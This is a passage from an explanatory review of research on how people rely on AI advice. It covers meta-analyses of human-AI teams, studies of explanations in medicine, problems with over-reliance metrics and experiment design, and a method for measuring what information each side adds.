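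The score may have replaced one part of the teams' search and let them do more of another, which would not be simple automation bias. However, the notes are indirect evidence, because a team may not have written down everything it considered.

Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This is less certain than the fall in injuries. The trial could not legally or practically include a group of families whose cases the algorithm decided, so the comparison relies on statistical assumptions. The trial also compared a score with no score, so it can't show whether adding a feature-importance explanation would have increased or reduced the benefit.

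It is hard to say which features of this agency made the difference. According to Grimon and Mills, the workers understood what information the algorithm used, unlike most of the workers Kawakami and colleagues interviewed. They also decided in groups, where one person can mention a fact that the others have overlooked. Teams elsewhere may have less time for discussion. Child-welfare screeners in Colorado usually reached a decision after one or two minutes of discussion, according to *Sibyl* (2021), a study of how they might use machine learning. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that such time limits, scarce resources and pressure from the organisation largely determine how workers make decisions, and that short experiments on isolated tasks miss these influences.

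Grimon and Mills describe a trial of a similar tool at a different agency. The trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in which families the agency investigated, but the pandemic disrupted it, and it was too small to show whether the tool reduced harm to children.

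## Reviews of the research, and disputes over how reliance is measured

Social workers in one trial made better decisions with a score than without it, but radiologists in another experiment gained nothing on average from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 to find out which result is more typical. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's help.

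### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

The experiments measured performance in different units, such as percentages of right answers or errors in dollars. Vaccaro and colleagues put the results on one scale with a measure called Hedges' $g$:

$$g\approx\frac{\text{average score with AI}-\text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

Suppose people alone get 60% of answers right, people with AI get 65%, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Then $g$ is about 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect.

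On average, people with AI did clearly better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern for generative AI, in an almost entirely different set of studies:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Size | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
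| People with AI against people alone (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), from 171 effect sizes |
| Difference when people saw an explanation | None that was significant | Larger gain over people alone (p = 0.002) |

Results vary widely around these averages. In the 2024 comparison with the better of the two, chance accounts for about 2% of the variation between results. The true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, so if they follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly −2.4 and 1.9. A company therefore can't learn much about its own tool from the average of −0.23.

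The results varied partly with whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both when people alone beat the AI ($g=0.46$), but did worse than the AI when the AI alone beat people ($g=-0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which an AI was 73% accurate at two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, below the AI alone. At identifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also better judge when to trust themselves.

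An AI's better average performance is not enough reason to leave every decision to it. The house-price tool may be more accurate than the buyer on nearly every house and still be badly wrong about the damp one. Neither analysis recorded whether people had information that the AI lacked, so the averages can't show how much difference that information makes.

### Did explanations matter?

The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in results between experiments with explanations and experiments without them. They suggest that researchers may want to put less emphasis on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. The test doesn't justify putting less emphasis on explanations, because the two groups of experiments also differed in their tasks and participants. The analysis also recorded only whether an explanation was present, so it put a SHAP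 chart in the same category as a highlighted route through a maze.

The positive result from 2026 is no more certain. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they call the analysis exploratory. They also excluded simple predictive models, which rules out many of the tools that come with feature-importance charts. The only difference they report is in the gain over people working alone, and that gain can grow simply because people defer more to an AI that is better than they are.

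AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. The paper acknowledges that this agreement does not prove accuracy, because two AI systems may make the same mistakes.

The evidence for dividing the work is promising but limited. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average effect was positive ($g=0.22$), with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did better on both comparisons, again in exploratory tests. This fits the divide-and-conquer rule for forecasts, although splitting a task into parts is not quite the same as adjusting a prediction for what it leaves out.

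### Reviews of explanations in medicine

There is less evidence on doctors, and it is weaker. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) screened 778 articles and found ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five, did not change in three, and depended on the kind of explanation in two. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

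The ten studies also measured different things. The largest, a survey of 295 physicians, found that those who considered an AI's results more explainable were more willing to trust it. This correlation doesn't show that adding explanations would raise trust. Another study treated radiologists' confidence in their own readings as a sign of trust, and a third study included only two physicians.

Two of the studies show why measuring trust is a poor substitute for measuring decisions. In one, marks on an X-ray helped doctors without radiology training make more accurate diagnoses but had little effect on trust. In the other, explanations made 41 physicians and pharmacists more inclined to accept an AI's recommendations but did not help them identify the wrong ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore warn that more trust is not a benefit in itself.

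*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) is a larger review, covering 51 studies. The reviewers judged only eight of them (15.7%) to have a low risk of bias, partly because they rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk and did not give the best rating to any study with fewer than 20. They call these thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". Imprecision from a small sample is different from bias, but a finding from six radiologists is still weak evidence.

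Heat maps and other feature-importance explanations were more often linked to better opinions of an AI, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that used similar cases, or concepts a doctor would recognise, were associated with both better opinions and better decisions. This agrees with the think-aloud experiment, in which similar examples helped people more than bar charts did. But the reviewers were comparing different studies of different diseases, so the type of explanation may not be the cause. They looked at understanding, trust, decisions, usefulness for action and preference, but not at whether clinicians noticed what the AI had left out.

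### An AI that is right 80 times in 100

All of this research needs some way to tell good reliance from bad. Suppose an AI judges whether each of 100 houses is worth its asking price, and is right about 80 of them. A person working alone is right about 60. If their mistakes are unrelated, the cases divide like this:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 48 | 32 |
| **AI wrong** | 12 | 8 |

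The person and the AI disagree about 44 houses, and the AI is right about 32 of them. Disagreement alone is therefore no reason to overrule the AI. If the person has no other way to tell which of its answers are wrong, the best policy is to always follow it. Yet by the usual definition, someone who does this over-relies on the AI in 20 cases.

The next table compares that person with three others.

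| What the person does | Agrees with the AI | Right | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Overrules it in half of the disagreements, at random | 78 | 70 | 14 | 16 |
| Overrules it in 22 disagreements and is right in 12 | 78 | 82 | 8 | 10 |
| Never looks at the AI | 56 | 60 | 8 | 32 |

A warning that moved people from the first row to the second would cut over-reliance from 20 cases to 14. Researchers who measured only over-reliance would call the warning a success, even though people would get ten more houses wrong.

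Agreement rates are no better as a measure of reliance. The people in the second and third rows agree with the AI equally often, but one of them is right about 12 more houses. A questionnaire might not distinguish them either, since both could rate their trust at five out of seven. The person who never looks at the AI still counts as over-relying on it eight times, because the person and the AI happened to make the same mistakes.

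Raees and Papangelis excluded from their review experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement, or how often people switched to the AI's answer. In most of the 22 papers they kept, people answered before they saw the AI's advice, which lets researchers distinguish someone who adopted a wrong answer from someone who would have given it anyway. The papers disagree about what appropriate reliance means, and the two most common conceptions each appear in ten of them. Seven studies found that attempts to improve appropriate reliance helped, five found harm, and six found no clear effect.

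Raees and Papangelis would not call it appropriate reliance when the first person accepts everything the AI says. Their standard is sensible for an organisation that employs someone to catch the AI's errors, since a person who accepts everything will catch none, but it is harsh on the person, who has made the best use of what they know.

Now suppose the person inspects the houses and finds damp in ten of them, and the AI is wrong about nine of those ten. Overruling the AI on all ten fixes nine answers and spoils one, which gives 88 correct answers in total. Someone who has seen the damp and still follows the AI every time is making a mistake, but their over-reliance count is 20, the same as for someone who follows it without inspecting anything. "Accepting a model's output when it is wrong" is therefore a workable description of what happened, but researchers also have to know what information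 the person had before they can call it an error of judgement.

### When can an experiment call a decision flawed?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, turn this into a general test. Researchers can blame participants for a bad decision only if a perfectly rational person, given the same information, could have worked out the best choice. To do so, that person would need to know the available choices, the possible outcomes, how the researchers will score each choice, and enough about how the information on the screen relates to the outcomes.

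Whether a choice counts as a mistake depends on how researchers score it. Suppose a person deciding whether to take an umbrella loses 100 points for getting wet and 50 for carrying it on a dry day, and the forecast gives a 40% chance of rain. Leaving the umbrella at home loses 40 points on average and taking it loses 30, so taking it is right even though the day will probably be dry. If researchers instead count how often people guess the weather correctly, leaving it at home is right. Participants who don't know the scoring rule can't know which choice the researchers will call a mistake.

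Hullman and colleagues applied the test to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. In 39 of them, researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of the 39 gave all participants enough information to find the best choice, and three more gave it to some groups. Four papers didn't describe their instructions well enough to tell whether participants had that information.

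One common fault is to tell participants how accurate an AI is overall but not how often each outcome occurs or how often each kind of prediction is right. Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary experiment in which people booking flights see an AI's prediction of whether a flight will be delayed, and some also see a LIME explanation. Those who see the explanation follow more wrong predictions, and the imaginary researchers conclude that the explanation causes over-reliance.

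An invented example shows the problem with that conclusion. In it, the AI is right about 80 of 100 flights, and each wrong decision costs 50 cents.

| AI's prediction | Flights | Delayed | On time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| On time | 80 | 8 | 72 |

Someone who always follows the AI makes 20 mistakes, while someone who ignores it and books every flight makes 16. The AI's warnings of delay are wrong more often than right, but participants who know only that it is "80% accurate" can't tell this. A researcher who counted reliance would record eight cases of over-reliance and eight of under-reliance for the person who books every flight, even though that is the better policy.

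Payment is another frequent problem. At least 25 of the 39 studies rewarded participants by one rule and judged them by another, and 14 paid everyone the same however well they did. Some researchers told people how accurate the AI had been on test data, then showed them cases on which it did better or worse. Others measured people against a perfect score that nobody could have reached from the information on the screen.

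An earlier draft, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024), describes a similar fault in a study of reoffending. If people see a defendant's details and a prediction but never learn how reliable the prediction is or what the defendant went on to do, they can't work out how much weight the prediction deserves. Telling them the outcome after each case helps, although each case teaches them only a little. The house-price experiments with practice rounds and true prices are stronger than many others in this respect.

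When participants do have enough information, researchers can ask where a decision went wrong. A house buyer might start with a wrong idea of typical prices, misread the chart, rely too much or too little on the prediction, or know what the house is worth and still make a poor offer. These mistakes need different remedies. Data scientists who mistook SHAP scores for predictions misread the chart, and a better tutorial might have helped them. The radiologists read the AI's probability correctly but combined it badly with their own estimates.

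### Objections to the test

Hullman and colleagues argue that if researchers rely on what participants already know about flights, houses or patients instead of telling them everything, the experiment also measures whether participants' earlier beliefs match the researchers' data. They suggest asking for each person's own prediction first and treating the task as a choice between that prediction and the AI's.

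This solution works well when the only question is whom to believe, but less well when the model leaves out a variable, because a person who knows about the damp should often start from the AI's price and go below it instead of choosing either answer. It would also be hard to tell participants everything a rational person would need without telling them how much the damp lowers the price, and whether they already know that is part of what the experiment is meant to test.

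Others might object that real decisions are vague and real people are not rational. Hullman and colleagues answer that the rational person is only a standard for comparison, and that vague instructions don't reproduce the goals people have outside the laboratory. For example, someone booking an imaginary flight has no real meeting to get to. Researchers can still study what people value, but they should describe the decisions without judging them as good or bad.

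Much of the evidence also remains valid despite the critique. If researchers assign people to groups at random and one group makes more accurate decisions, the difference in how the groups were treated caused it, even if nobody could have found the best choice. The finding that biased AI made clinicians less accurate comes from this kind of comparison. The claim that the clinicians reasoned badly when they followed the AI needs more support.

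### Measuring what each side could add

Instead of counting right and wrong acceptances, researchers can estimate how much useful information the person and the AI each have that the other lacks. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, propose a way to do this, which they base on the same idea of a perfectly rational decision-maker. Their starting point is that any information people use should show up in their decisions. To find what an AI could add to human judgement, a researcher would:

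1. Collect past cases with the person's decision, the AI's prediction and the actual outcome.
2. Train a program to estimate the chance of each outcome from the person's decisions alone, and train another that also uses the AI's predictions.
3. Find the choice with the highest expected payoff in each case, according to each program.
4. Compare the average payoffs of the two sets of choices.

As a formula, the value that new information $V$ adds to existing decisions $D$ is

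$$\text{added value}=R(D,V)-R(D)$$

where $R$ is the average payoff from making the best possible use of whatever stands in the brackets. To find what the person could add to the AI, one swaps their roles.

In the example of the 100 houses, with one point for each right answer, the person's answers alone score 60. The best policy using both the person's and the AI's answers scores 80, so the AI adds 20 points. The person's answers add nothing to the AI's, because the AI is more likely to be right when they disagree. But if the records include the damp in ten houses, using that information raises the AI's score from 80 to 88. Measuring these gains distinguishes a person who has nothing to contribute from one whose information isn't being used, which a count of over-reliance can't do.

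The calculation gives an upper limit on what people could gain rather than a forecast. A low value can mean either that the information is useless or that the decisions already reflect it. If nobody recorded the damp, the method can detect it only through the person's answers. If a buyer rejects damp houses but also rejects many sound ones for bad reasons, those answers will be only weakly related to damp.

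Guo and colleagues tried the method on chest X-rays, using blood tests as the standard for whether a patient had a heart problem. The radiologists' written reports and each of five AI models contained information the other lacked. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value available from all the information, and people's own decisions contained about 15%. With the AI's help, people reached only about 30%, so they left much of the AI's information unused.

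The same analysis can identify clues that people overlook. Knowing that a face flickered in a video would have improved people's decisions more than it would have improved the AI's predictions, which suggests that the AI was already making better use of this clue. An explanation could therefore point out the flicker and leave out clues that people already use.

### An explanation of what the user has not yet used

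Guo and colleagues built such an explanation, called ILIV-SHAP. It divides among the features the extra payoff that a prediction could bring to someone who already has people's usual judgements, whereas ordinary SHAP divides the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. ILIV-SHAP keeps the Shapley formula's weights but replaces $v(S)$, the expected prediction, with $u(S)$, the expected gain from giving someone with those judgements the model's prediction from the features in $S$ alone. A feature that strongly affects the price can therefore get a small share if people already take it into account.

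In an experiment with 421 people, each participant priced 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with an AI. Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers disguised two as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so people could hardly use them. One AI used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the six-fact AI's data to make the two about equally accurate, so the AIs differed mainly in how much they could add to people's own judgement.

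People using the six-fact AI reduced their average error by 5.96 percentage points with no explanation, 5.88 with an ordinary SHAP chart, and 6.94 when the chart also highlighted the features ILIV-SHAP picked out. The SHAP chart alone did not help, which matches most of the earlier experiments, but adding the highlights brought a modest improvement.

With the four-fact AI, people who saw the highlights reduced their error by 5.31 points, less than the average of 5.96 across all three groups. If the groups were about the same size, the other two must have averaged about 6.3, so the highlights seem to have done harm when the AI had little to add. The six-fact AI's slightly larger overall reduction, 6.24 points against 5.96, apparently came only from the people who saw highlights.

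Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, because they built the AI's advantage into it. They call for tests in real use, where either the person or the AI may have information the other lacks. Their participants lacked facts that the AI had, whereas the house buyer knows about the damp and the AI doesn't. ILIV-SHAP, like ordinary SHAP, can't highlight it. The underlying calculation could still help the tool's developers. For instance, if past buyers' estimates improve on the tool's prices for older houses, the developers would know that buyers are noticing something the tool misses. They could tell users to trust their own inspection more for such houses, or ask buyers what they saw and start recording it.
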